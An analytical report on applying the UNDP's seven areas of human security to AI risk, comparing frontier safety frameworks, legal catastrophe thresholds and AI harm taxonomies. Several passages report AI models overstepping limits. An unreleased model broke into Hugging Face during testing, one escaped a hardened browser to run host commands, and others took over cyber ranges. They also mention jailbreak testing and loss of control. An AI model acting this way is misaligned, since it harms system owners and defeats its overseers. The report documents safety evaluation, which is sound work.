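# Human security and AI risk: can the UNDP's seven areas widen assessment from catastrophe to everyday harm?

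## What is human security, and what are its seven areas?

Human security is the view that governments and international bodies should put the security of people first, protecting them from both chronic threats and sudden disruptions of daily life. Its best-known version comes from the *Human Development Report 1994*, published by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the UN agency that works on poverty and development. Written by a team led by the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq, the report groups threats to people under seven areas of security: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political.

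The seven areas from 1994 may now have a new use in finding everyday harm from AI. AI companies and governments put much of their work on AI risk into catastrophes, meaning events that kill very many people or cause enormous financial loss. One person's loss of a job or welfare payment because of an AI system falls far below that threshold, and so do a million such losses if assessors count them one at a time.

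### From territory to people

Haq's team wrote after the cold war had ended, when world military spending had fallen for six years and a World Summit for Social Development was due in Copenhagen in March 1995. Governments could choose to redirect money from their military budgets. UNDP calculated that, even after the fall, military spending equalled the combined yearly income of half of humanity.

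UNDP objected that officials took "security" to mean defending territory against attack, protecting national interests abroad, or avoiding nuclear war. It changed the referent, meaning whoever or whatever a security policy should keep safe, from the state and its borders to the person. It argued that many conflicts now broke out within nations, and that ordinary people had other worries. UNDP's field offices had asked people what made them feel secure, and the chapter prints answers from eleven countries. A shoe-mender in Thailand spoke of having enough for the children to eat, and a schoolgirl in Ghana spoke of walking at night without being raped, while only a pupil in Kuwait mentioned an invasion.

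Eleven answers illustrate but do not prove the claim that most people's insecurity comes more from daily life than from "the dread of a cataclysmic world event", though the claim is plausible. UNDP also wrote that people had always exaggerated the prospect of nuclear suicide. That claim is much weaker, because what people worry about does not show how likely a nuclear war was. The same chapter does warn of a small nuclear weapon in terrorist hands, but anyone who applies its list to AI should know that UNDP dismissed one catastrophic risk in the same text.

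The shift was also a return to an older idea. In June 1945 the US secretary of state, reporting on the San Francisco conference that set up the United Nations, described peace as a battle on two fronts. Victory meant freedom from fear on the security front and freedom from want on the economic and social front. UNDP argued that the UN had since favoured the first and neglected the second. It called for "much greater stress" on people's security, which still leaves a place for territorial security, and for relying on development where governments had relied on arms.

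### The definition

UNDP defined human security as safety from chronic threats such as hunger, disease and repression, and protection from "sudden and hurtful disruptions in the ..." at home, at work or in the community. For example, a family that has never had clean water lives with a chronic threat, while a clerk whose office suddenly closes faces a disruption. Both occur in rich and poor countries. UNDP acknowledged that people recognise human security more easily when it is missing.

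Haq's team distinguished human security from human development, UNDP's earlier idea of widening people's choices. Human security means that people can use those choices safely and freely, with some confidence that today's opportunities will still be there tomorrow. The distinction is useful for AI because the same tool can widen choices and make them less dependable. For example, an app can give a driver more ways to find work, but the driver can lose that work if an automated check closes the account.

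Human security has four characteristics. It is universal, since unemployment, drugs, crime and pollution trouble people everywhere, though not equally. Its components are interdependent, so a famine or an epidemic in one country affects others. It is people-centred, meaning that it is concerned with how people live in a society and how freely they exercise their choices. And it is easier to ensure through early prevention than later intervention. UNDP gave two examples of this last point. HIV/AIDS cost roughly $240 billion in the 1980s, and a few billion spent on primary health care and family planning education could have helped contain it. UN operations in Somalia cost more than $2 billion in 1993, and a similar sum spent on development ten years earlier might have averted the crisis. Both examples compare actual costs with those of a programme that never took place, so they make prevention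 look cheap but don't show that it would have worked.

### The seven areas

Economic security requires an assured basic income, usually from work and, as a last resort, from a publicly financed safety net. UNDP estimated that only about a quarter of the world's people were secure by that standard. The threats include unemployment, temporary and informal work, inflation, falling real wages and cuts to benefits. The area also covers homelessness, as one of the most severe effects of these threats. In *Evolution of Thinking and Research on Human and Personal Security 1994-2013*, a review for UNDP's Human Development Report Office, Gasper and Gómez (2014) remark that shelter could easily be an area of its own.

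Food security means that everyone can always get basic food, physically and at a price they can pay. People can starve when food is available but too expensive. In the Bengal famine of 1943, between two and three million people died, although the supply of foodgrains per head was 9% higher than in 1941. War spending had driven prices beyond what farm labourers could afford, and speculators and panic buyers drove them higher. UNDP stressed poor distribution and a lack of purchasing power as threats, far more than overall scarcity. Food security is therefore hard to separate from economic security. UNDP traced access to food to assets, work and income, and people who cannot buy bread have usually lost their income first.

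UNDP never quite defined health security. The chapter starts with causes of death. Infectious and parasitic diseases killed 17 million people a year in developing countries, and circulatory diseases killed 5.5 million in industrial ones. It then covers unequal access to care. Industrial countries had one doctor for every 400 people, while developing countries had one for nearly 7,000, and 39 million people in the United States had no health insurance in 1992. The chapter lists polluted water here as a cause of diarrhoea and two pages later as an environmental threat.

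Environmental security concerns the physical surroundings people depend on. Haq's team discussed global problems such as ozone loss separately and dealt here with damage within countries, including water scarcity, deforestation, desertification and air pollution. Sudden disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak and the Chernobyl reactor accident also count. But industrial accidents appear under personal security too, so a leak from a chemical plant falls under both areas. Gasper and Gómez make the more basic objection that a safe environment is largely a means to health and other things people value. They also object that this part of the chapter describes a mixed set of threats without identifying a separate environmental good that people might lose.

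Personal security is mainly safety from physical violence, which UNDP thought was perhaps the most vital aspect of security. The violence may come from the person's own state (torture), another state (war), a hostile ethnic group or a criminal. The chapter also lists rape, domestic violence, child abuse, and the harm people do to themselves through suicide or drugs. It includes traffic accidents too, as the leading cause of death among people aged 15 to 30 in industrial countries. Torture by the state, the first threat on the list, is also one of the main threats under political security.

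Community security is the safety that most people get from belonging to a group, such as a family, an organisation or an ethnic community, which gives them an identity and practical help. The threats to it are the decline of the extended family, the erosion of languages and cultures by mass media, and discrimination and violence between ethnic groups. UNDP gave particular attention to the 300 million indigenous people in 70 countries. It also lists ethnic violence as a threat to personal security. A harder problem, which the chapter acknowledges, is that groups also harm their own members, for example through bonded labour and female genital mutilation. Protecting a group's traditions may leave a girl inside it unsafe, so it is unclear whether community security is meant to protect the group or its members. An approach that UNDP describes as people-centred should put the girl's safety first.

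Political security means living in a society that honours people's basic human rights. The threats are state repression, political detention, disappearance, military intervention, and government control over ideas and information. UNDP relied on a 1993 Amnesty International survey, which found political repression, systematic torture, ill treatment or disappearance in 110 countries. It proposed the ratio of military spending to spending on education and health as an indicator. In 1980 that ratio was 8 to 1 in Iraq and 5 to 1 in Somalia. The scope of this area depends on what "basic human rights" covers. Gasper and Gómez observe that if it covers all basic civil and political rights, political security could absorb much or all of personal security. They suggest that it perhaps means political rights alone, but the inclusion of torture in the Amnesty figures counts against that reading.

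### Was the list complete?

The seven areas are not a complete list. UNDP wrote that the threats to human security are many, but "most can be considered under seven main categories". Education, for example, has no area of its own. In the same chapter, UNDP also discusses six threats that cross borders, including drug trafficking, international terrorism and excessive migration, and acknowledges that there are others. It warns that a threat to one element of human security is likely to spread to all the rest.

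Gasper and Gómez call the list a rough starting point, put together quickly and without a single criterion for what counts as an area. Haq barely mentioned it, if at all, when he presented the report. Gasper and Gómez say the list survived partly because food, health, environment and several of the other areas match existing ministries. Gasper (2020), in *Human Security*, calls this fit both convenient and dangerous, because each office may be tempted to treat its own area in isolation. Gasper and Gómez (2015) had already judged the attempt to divide security into compartments a failure. Harm in one area can lead to harm in another. If the police arrest a man by mistake, he may lose his wages while he is in a cell, and his flat a month later.

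For AI, the gaps matter less than how the list is read. Gasper and Gómez also read the seven areas as things people value and can lose, not as a list of specific threats. UNDP did not keep to this strictly, as the environmental pages show, but it is the most useful way to read the list. AI then needs no eighth area because it counts as a cause of loss in the existing seven, and an assessor can ask how any AI system affects each of them.

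### Later versions

Governments that took up the idea disagreed about how much of it to keep. Canada and Norway favoured a narrower version, built on freedom from fear. The Canadian version, as Gasper describes it, covered only violent threats to people's bodies and sometimes to their property, while the broad version became associated with Japan and the UN. In support of the narrow version, *What is human security?* notes that the broad 1994 concept has rarely guided research programmes. But the narrow version discards most of the seven areas. It keeps violence, wherever that appears on the list, and drops unemployment and hunger. An assessor who adopted it for AI would examine an autonomous weapon and ignore a faulty benefits system. Gasper thinks the dispute has mattered less than it seemed, because violence, poverty, health and the environment affect one another so strongly that anyone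 who works on violence has to study the others too.

Japan's government also started the independent Commission on Human Security, chaired by Sadako Ogata, a former UN High Commissioner for Refugees, and the economist Amartya Sen. Its 2003 report, *Human Security Now*, describes the aim as protecting "the vital core of all human lives" in ways that enhance freedom and fulfilment. The vital core is a set of elementary rights and freedoms that form the basis of survival, livelihood and dignity. Threats to it count when they are critical (severe) and pervasive (widespread). The commission refused to itemise the core, saying that what people consider vital varies between individuals and societies. The report therefore offers something like a threshold but lacks the list found in the 1994 text, which sets no threshold. An assessor who wants both has to combine two documents that are not fully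 compatible.

The Commission paired protection with empowerment. Protection is what states, international agencies, charities and companies do to shield people from threats. Empowerment is whatever enables people to cope and to act for themselves. Sen added that countries such as South Korea and Thailand had combined growth with equity for years, but this gave very little protection to the people who lost their jobs in the Asian crisis of 1997–99. Even when people share the gains from growth, they may not share the losses in a downturn. Similarly, a forecast that AI will make a country richer on average would not show whether people who lose out would be protected.

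UN member states agreed on a common wording in the UN General Assembly's *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security of the 2005 World Summit* (2012), usually known as resolution 66/290, which they adopted without a vote on 10 September 2012. It keeps the broad definition, covering both freedom from fear and freedom from want, but does not repeat the seven areas. Much of the text is meant to reassure governments that human security does not replace state security, involves no threat or use of force, creates no new legal obligations for states, and differs from the responsibility to protect, the doctrine under which outside powers may step in to stop mass atrocities. UNDP returned to the subject in a 2022 special report that included digital technology, but the concept remains a way of looking at problems, and the resolution gives no one grounds to sue an AI developer or a ministry.

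### Harm, hazard, risk and referent

Any assessment of AI risk needs four terms, which an invented case can explain. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to read applications for disability benefit and refuse those that look weak. A woman with a valid claim is refused and cannot pay her rent. Harm is the damage a person actually suffers, in this case her inability to pay rent. A hazard is a source of possible harm, in this case the system's tendency to misread handwritten letters from doctors. The hazard exists even in weeks when no such letter arrives.

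Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. If the office receives 20,000 valid claims a year and the system wrongly refuses one in a hundred, 200 people go without money they are entitled to. How bad that is depends on their savings and on how long an appeal takes. Protection, in the Commission's sense, might be a rule that an official must check every refusal. Empowerment might be a letter that gives the reason in plain words and explains how to contest it.

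The claimant is the referent here, the person whose security is being assessed. If the referent were the office's budget, the 200 wrongful refusals would count as a saving, and the errors that mattered would be payments to people who do not qualify. Frene Ginwala, then speaker of South Africa's National Assembly, wrote in the Commission on Human Security's report that states should not be the "sole or main referent of security". She suggested replacing them with people's interests or those of humanity as a collective. In much of the discussion of AI catastrophe, the referent is humanity as a collective, and 200 tenants behind on their rent are too few to affect an assessment at that scale.

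## How do frontier AI frameworks define a catastrophic risk?

Frontier frameworks are the rules that AI companies publish for testing their most capable models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards those models need. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve such frameworks, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The frameworks, and the laws that followed them, define a catastrophe partly by its size, in deaths or dollars, and partly by the capabilities a model would need to cause it. The size determines which dangers a company looks for, and the capabilities determine when it has to act.

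### From a danger to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the easiest to follow because OpenAI publicly applied it to a model called GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The process has five steps.

OpenAI first uses five criteria to choose which dangers to track. There must be a plausible path from the model to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the abilities that could lead to it. The harm must be severe. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel it at once or there is no feasible way to put it right. The three areas that currently qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI is still studying a second list of areas, which includes nuclear and radiological threats.

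The companies next describe the path to harm, which they call a threat model. In biology, someone with only basic technical training gets enough help from a model to make a known biological or chemical weapon, which would make terrorist attacks with such weapons more likely. For Astra, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two paths to severe cyber harm. Malicious users could break into critical systems with the model's help, or the model could attack something that nobody had authorised it to touch. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports a recent example of the second path, in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do.

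The third step is to set a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do. OpenAI has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, while one at the Critical level could create an unprecedented kind of danger. The Critical criteria for cybersecurity describe two capabilities and do not mention victims. A model meets them if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

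Then the company tests the model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In an expert-led assessment, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

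Finally, a model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities, and added monitoring that can stop a task automatically. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other safeguards would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI judged that the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

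The framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training and promised to extend the framework, which dates from April 2025.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic started from much the same design. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, which the company identifies by analysing the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, approves of several changes but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

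According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy tied each capability level to required protections, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put these protections in place in time. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) discusses Risk Reports and their external review at length, and puts its notes on the safety levels in an appendix.

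### How large is a catastrophe?

OpenAI defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It deliberately set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it says its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Anthropic had used figures of the same order of magnitude as examples of catastrophe in the first version of its policy, in 2023. Anthropic (2026) still calls the policy its voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks.

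Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the phrase "severe risks" and, like the earlier version, relies on Critical Capability Levels. At these levels, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. They are hard to compare with OpenAI's figures because they do not specify a number of victims.

Lawmakers set a much lower threshold, although GovAI notes that they built partly on the companies' frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.

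The incident must also happen in one of three ways. The model may give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it may escape the control of its developer or user.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to rework it to more closely follow California's law.

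OpenAI uses two definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's law and the EU's code for general-purpose AI, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A cyberattack that killed 300 people would far exceed that threshold but fall far below "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophe differently. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is also slightly looser than California's definition, because it says that systemic risks include single incidents of this size, so other risks could also qualify.

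### Sixty deaths, or one death sixty times

The single-incident clause excludes more harms than the numerical threshold does, as two invented cases illustrate. In the first, an unsupervised AI agent attacks a hospital's network overnight, and sixty patients die. In the second, sixty people die over two years because the same company's chatbot gave each of them bad advice about their medicines.

In California, a cyberattack carried out without human oversight can count as a catastrophe if it kills more than 50 people in a single incident. Sixty separate incidents with one death each would not count, even if the number of such incidents rose to six thousand.

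The meaning of "incident" is open to some argument. If one faulty update to the chatbot had led to all sixty deaths, a lawyer could argue that the update was the incident. But the case would probably still fail, because bad medical advice is not on California's list.

The clause has the same effect on financial losses. If a benefits system wrongly takes $1,500 from each of a million people, they lose $1.5 billion in total, which is more than the legal threshold of $1 billion. But the losses don't meet that threshold under the clause, because they come from a million separate decisions.

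OpenAI's own definition of severe harm has no such clause, but its fifth criterion for tracking a danger, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable, has a similar effect. Slow harms seldom meet this criterion because a company can usually withdraw a product after the first few deaths. A product that killed thousands of people over ten years could therefore meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm without falling under any danger that OpenAI tracks.

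### Europe's broad definition and short list

The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for a risk specific to the most advanced abilities of general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many different tasks. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale.

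This definition has no minimum number of deaths, and the harm need not come from one incident. Harm to the people who took the chatbot's advice could in principle count as a public health harm, but someone would still have to show that it came from the model's advanced abilities and could spread widely.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, is much more selective. It singles out four risks that every company following its safety chapter must assess:

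- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

The Code also requires companies to consider what other risks a model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and to decide whether any of them is systemic. They must analyse any that are. If a company decides that no other risk is systemic, it has only the four to deal with.

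After describing how it identifies systemic risks, OpenAI lists these four as the ones its framework currently addresses. Public health and fundamental rights are not separate categories, although the Act names both. Other companies' frameworks may cover more, but OpenAI's shows how a broad legal definition can become a short list in practice.

OpenAI does not treat even these four risks equally. It describes three tiers of danger each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and estimates how likely and how severe those harms would be. It has no such tiers for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release catches influence campaigns better than testing beforehand, which is plausible because a campaign depends on who runs it and whom it reaches.

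OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its main framework only a year earlier, when Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI then included manipulation in a document it wrote to meet legal requirements, so the European rules seem to have added one risk to the company's list.

### What a cyber range measures

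Testing is much further along for cyberattacks than for manipulation. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, runs cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. Most simpler tests check one skill at a time. The institute notes that a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts hours, days or weeks. Its earlier range, The Last Ones, had 32 steps and imitated a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

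By December the AI Security Institute had a much harder cyber range, Zero Energy, and OpenAI's newest models had beaten it. The network had stronger security controls, and its builders had not planted a way in, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

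| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

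This is a very good measurement because a model either takes over the network or fails, so nobody has to argue about the score. Testers can repeat the test, calculate the cost of a success and compare models. The task is also close to OpenAI's Critical threshold, which describes new attacks on hardened targets without human guidance. The institute said its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

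The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the models ran with their cyber safeguards off, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Switching the safeguards off is the right way to find out what a model can do, but the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released version. Because no security team was watching, it is also harder to say how the models would fare against a well-defended company.

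Inferring a catastrophe from a captured network is a bigger step. Zero Energy has no patients or customers, so a perfect score cannot show whether a similar attack would kill sixty people or set a company's work back by a week. That part of the case rests on the threat model, which is an argument about what attackers would do with the ability and how that would affect people who depend on the systems they attack.

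### What the definitions leave out

The welfare office that wrongly refuses 200 disability claims a year would meet only two of OpenAI's five criteria. The system could plausibly cause the harm, and an auditor could measure it by checking a sample of files. But the harm is not severe by OpenAI's definition, and it is not net new, since officials wrongly refused claims long before AI. It is also neither instantaneous nor irremediable, because a successful appeal can restore the money, even if it comes too late to save the claimant's home. A national system with 200,000 wrongful refusals would fail the same three criteria.

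Many other harms fall outside the definitions. Some build up one person at a time, so no single incident is large enough to qualify. Some are old harms that AI makes easier to cause or more common. Others depend on where someone installs a system and whom it affects, which a company cannot easily test before release.

Small groups are at a particular disadvantage. A community of forty people cannot reach California's threshold for deaths even if everyone in it dies. Their deaths would count only as part of a larger disaster, or if property damage exceeded $1 billion.

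OpenAI says that its wider safety work covers many harms below its threshold, and Google DeepMind refers to other practices at Google for risks outside its framework. But the numerical thresholds in California's law and OpenAI's frameworks count only deaths, injuries and money. Wrongful arrests that injure no one and cost little, or votes that people were unable to cast, add almost nothing to those totals, however many people are affected.

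## How do the seven areas compare with existing lists of AI harms?

Some lists of AI harms include wrongful arrest, which the thresholds for catastrophe leave out. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) puts it under loss of liberty and has a separate entry for loss of the right to vote freely. There are dozens of such taxonomies, which are structured lists of the kinds of harm AI can cause. Many of them already cover everyday harm, so the question is what the UNDP's seven areas, which date from 1994, would add to these newer and much longer lists.

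### Where the lists come from

The largest collection of AI risks is the AI Risk Repository, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, compiled it from existing lists. Their search returned 17,288 records, and experts recommended more. They kept 74 documents that classify AI risks and extracted 1,725 risks from them. They then applied an existing classification to these risks and revised it until it fit them.

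The result is a Domain Taxonomy with seven domains and 24 subdomains, ranging from discrimination to the welfare of AI systems. A separate Causal Taxonomy records whether a person or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was deliberate, and whether it arose before or after release. The latest version, from December 2025, added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). On average, the documents cover only eight of the 24 subdomains, so anyone who relies on one document will probably miss most of the subdomains.

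Other researchers started from past incidents. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, spent a year annotating about 100 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on English-language news. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) presents a framework based on that work. It defines an AI harm as involving someone or something that suffers harm or plausibly could, an AI system, and a direct link between the two. The link must be strong enough that the harm would not have happened if the system had behaved differently.

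CSET's framework separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or a violation of privacy, because annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm than about tangible harm. They agreed most consistently about deaths. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience for the fans, while others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

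Abercrombie and colleagues worked with AIAAIC, an independent project that had documented more than 1,500 AI incidents and controversies. Over 25 volunteers drafted a taxonomy of harms, asked outside experts for comments and tested it on 39 incidents, producing more than 1,000 annotations. They compared their answers and rewrote definitions that led to disagreement. The published version has nine types of harm and 69 specific harms. One of these is the loss of benefits or entitlements, which a woman suffers when an AI system refuses her valid disability claim. Nobody outside the working group had tested the taxonomy when it came out, so it is unclear how well others could use it.

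Anthropic has a much shorter list. Its Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risks, but the team that writes its rules for users also works with the Unified Harm Framework. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), this framework covers physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, and harm to individual autonomy. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic's New AI Harm Framework Invites Risk Nuance to Today's Models* adds that the psychological dimension includes cognitive functioning and the economic dimension includes property. Anthropic describes the framework as a "structured lens", not a formal grading system. The team considers how likely and how widespread misuse would be, but Anthropic has published no thresholds for these harms like those it has for catastrophic risks.

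The *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, has narrowed its scope. The 2025 edition included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is limited to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves such matters to other bodies, including a UN scientific panel. It still has chapters on jobs and human autonomy, so it isn't only about catastrophe.

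### Cause, fault or loss

Two neighbours cannot pay their rent. One is the woman whose disability claim was refused by the welfare office's AI system because it misread her doctor's handwriting. The other sent a month's rent to a criminal who used AI to imitate her son's voice.

A list that sorts by cause separates these cases, because one is a malfunction and the other is misuse. Bengio and colleagues sort most of their chapters this way, under the headings of malicious use and malfunctions. Their third heading, systemic risks, covers the effects of widespread use, but the EU AI Act gives that term a different meaning. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, CSET also returned to its incident data to study how harms come about. Anyone trying to prevent the next case needs to know how the harm came about, since better handwriting recognition would not stop the criminal.

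Sorting harms by system property means asking what is wrong with the AI, such as whether it is biased, unreliable or too opaque to check. The welfare system is unreliable, but the voice generator did what its developer built it to do, so a list of faults has no obvious place for the second neighbour's case.

Developers tend to think of AI risks as faults in the model. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined the risks that developers describe in model cards, the information sheets that accompany models on Hugging Face. Of the risks mentioned, 44% involved discrimination and toxic content, 37% involved system failures and limitations, and only 4% involved malicious use, which accounted for 22% of the cases in the AI Incident Database. Developers can test a model for bias before release, but they have little idea who will later use it for fraud.

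Both neighbours lost their rent money, so a list that sorts harms by what the victim loses puts both cases under economic security. UNDP's seven areas all sort harms this way, at least when they are read as things people value and can lose. The lists from CSET, AIAAIC and Anthropic mostly do too, so sorting by loss is not new to AI.

Unlike existing lists of AI harms, UNDP's list starts from what people need to live securely. An incident database contains only what somebody has noticed and reported. Rao and colleagues found that socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18% of the risks in MIT's repository but only 4% of recorded incidents. They think this is because slow harms are harder to trace and less likely to reach the news, which is more plausible than such harms being rare.

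The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* has the same problem as California's single-incident clause. It uses a language model to rate the harm in each incident separately, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs to AI. An official using the seven areas can ask how a system affects incomes before there is any incident to report.

The lists also differ in who or what can be harmed. For CSET, the harmed "entity" may be a person, company, product or infrastructure. AIAAIC's taxonomy likewise includes damage to business operations and unfair loss of market share. UNDP's approach is concerned with harm to people, so a company's bankruptcy matters because its staff lose their wages. This makes the seven areas less suitable for a company's risk register but more suitable for identifying which people are worse off.

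### Placing MIT's subdomains in the seven areas

MIT's Domain Taxonomy defines some entries by cause ("malicious actors"), some by system property ("lack of transparency") and some by loss ("environmental harm"). It is also the broadest of these lists, so it is a good test of how much the seven areas can cover.

The coding below is original to this report and does not come from MIT or UNDP. A subdomain goes into an area if MIT's short description of it includes a loss that UNDP listed under that area, or a very similar one. Knock-on effects do not count, because following every chain of effects would put every subdomain in every area. Political security here covers only repression, interference in politics, and control over ideas and information. If it included every human right, much of the table would fall under it.

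| MIT subdomain | Area | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Discrimination and misrepresentation | Community | Unequal treatment of groups |
| 1.2 Toxic content | Personal, community | Violence and child abuse; hate speech |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | Community | Worse results for some groups |
| 2.1 Loss of privacy | Economic | Identity theft, but not the loss of privacy as such |
| 2.2 Security weaknesses and attacks on AI | None | A weakness in the system |
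| 3.1 False or misleading information | Economic, health | Material and physical harm to people who believe it |
| 3.2 Polluted information and loss of shared reality | Community, political | Weaker social cohesion and political processes |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence | Political | Propaganda, censorship and manipulation of politics |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Personal, health | Violence; disease from biological weapons |
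| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Economic, personal | Stolen money; blackmail and sexual imagery |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Health, community | Unsafe use in medical emergencies; weaker social ties |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | None | No area covers control over one's own life |
| 6.1 Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | Economic | Unequal access to resources |
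| 6.2 Inequality and worse jobs | Economic | Lost or poorer work |
| 6.3 Devaluation of human effort | Economic, community | Disrupted creative industries; more uniform culture |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | None | A reason why developers release unsafe systems |
| 6.5 Governance failure | None | A failure to control other risks |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | Environmental | Energy use, materials and carbon emissions |
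| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | None | A fault in the system's behaviour |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | Personal | Mass harm, for example with weapons |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | None | Unreliable performance |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency | None | Decisions that nobody can explain |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | None | The possible victim is an AI system |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | None | Failures in how AI systems interact |

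Eight subdomains fit one area, seven fit two and nine fit none. Economic and community security each appear six times, personal security four times, health security three times, political security twice, environmental security once and food security not at all.

Some of these decisions could easily have gone the other way. Dangerous capabilities are a property of a system, and they are in the table only because MIT's description mentions mass harm. A biological weapon is a means of violence, so a stricter coder might leave out health. With both changes, the count would be eight, six and ten. Concentrated power is also doubtful, because UNDP's political threats come mostly from governments, while concentrated power may come from a company. UNDP's main concern under personal security is physical violence, which sexual imagery made with AI does not involve, but the imagery is close enough to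 the sexual abuse on UNDP's list to be included. Carbon emissions are a global problem, and UNDP discussed such problems outside its environmental area.

A second coder would probably move several rows. Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders can sort risks reliably with their taxonomy. Rao and colleagues had a language model sort the repository's risks into MIT's seven domains, and it agreed with MIT's coding 83% of the time. Many of the mismatched risks reasonably belonged in more than one domain. The exact totals in the table therefore matter less than the reasons some rows fit badly.

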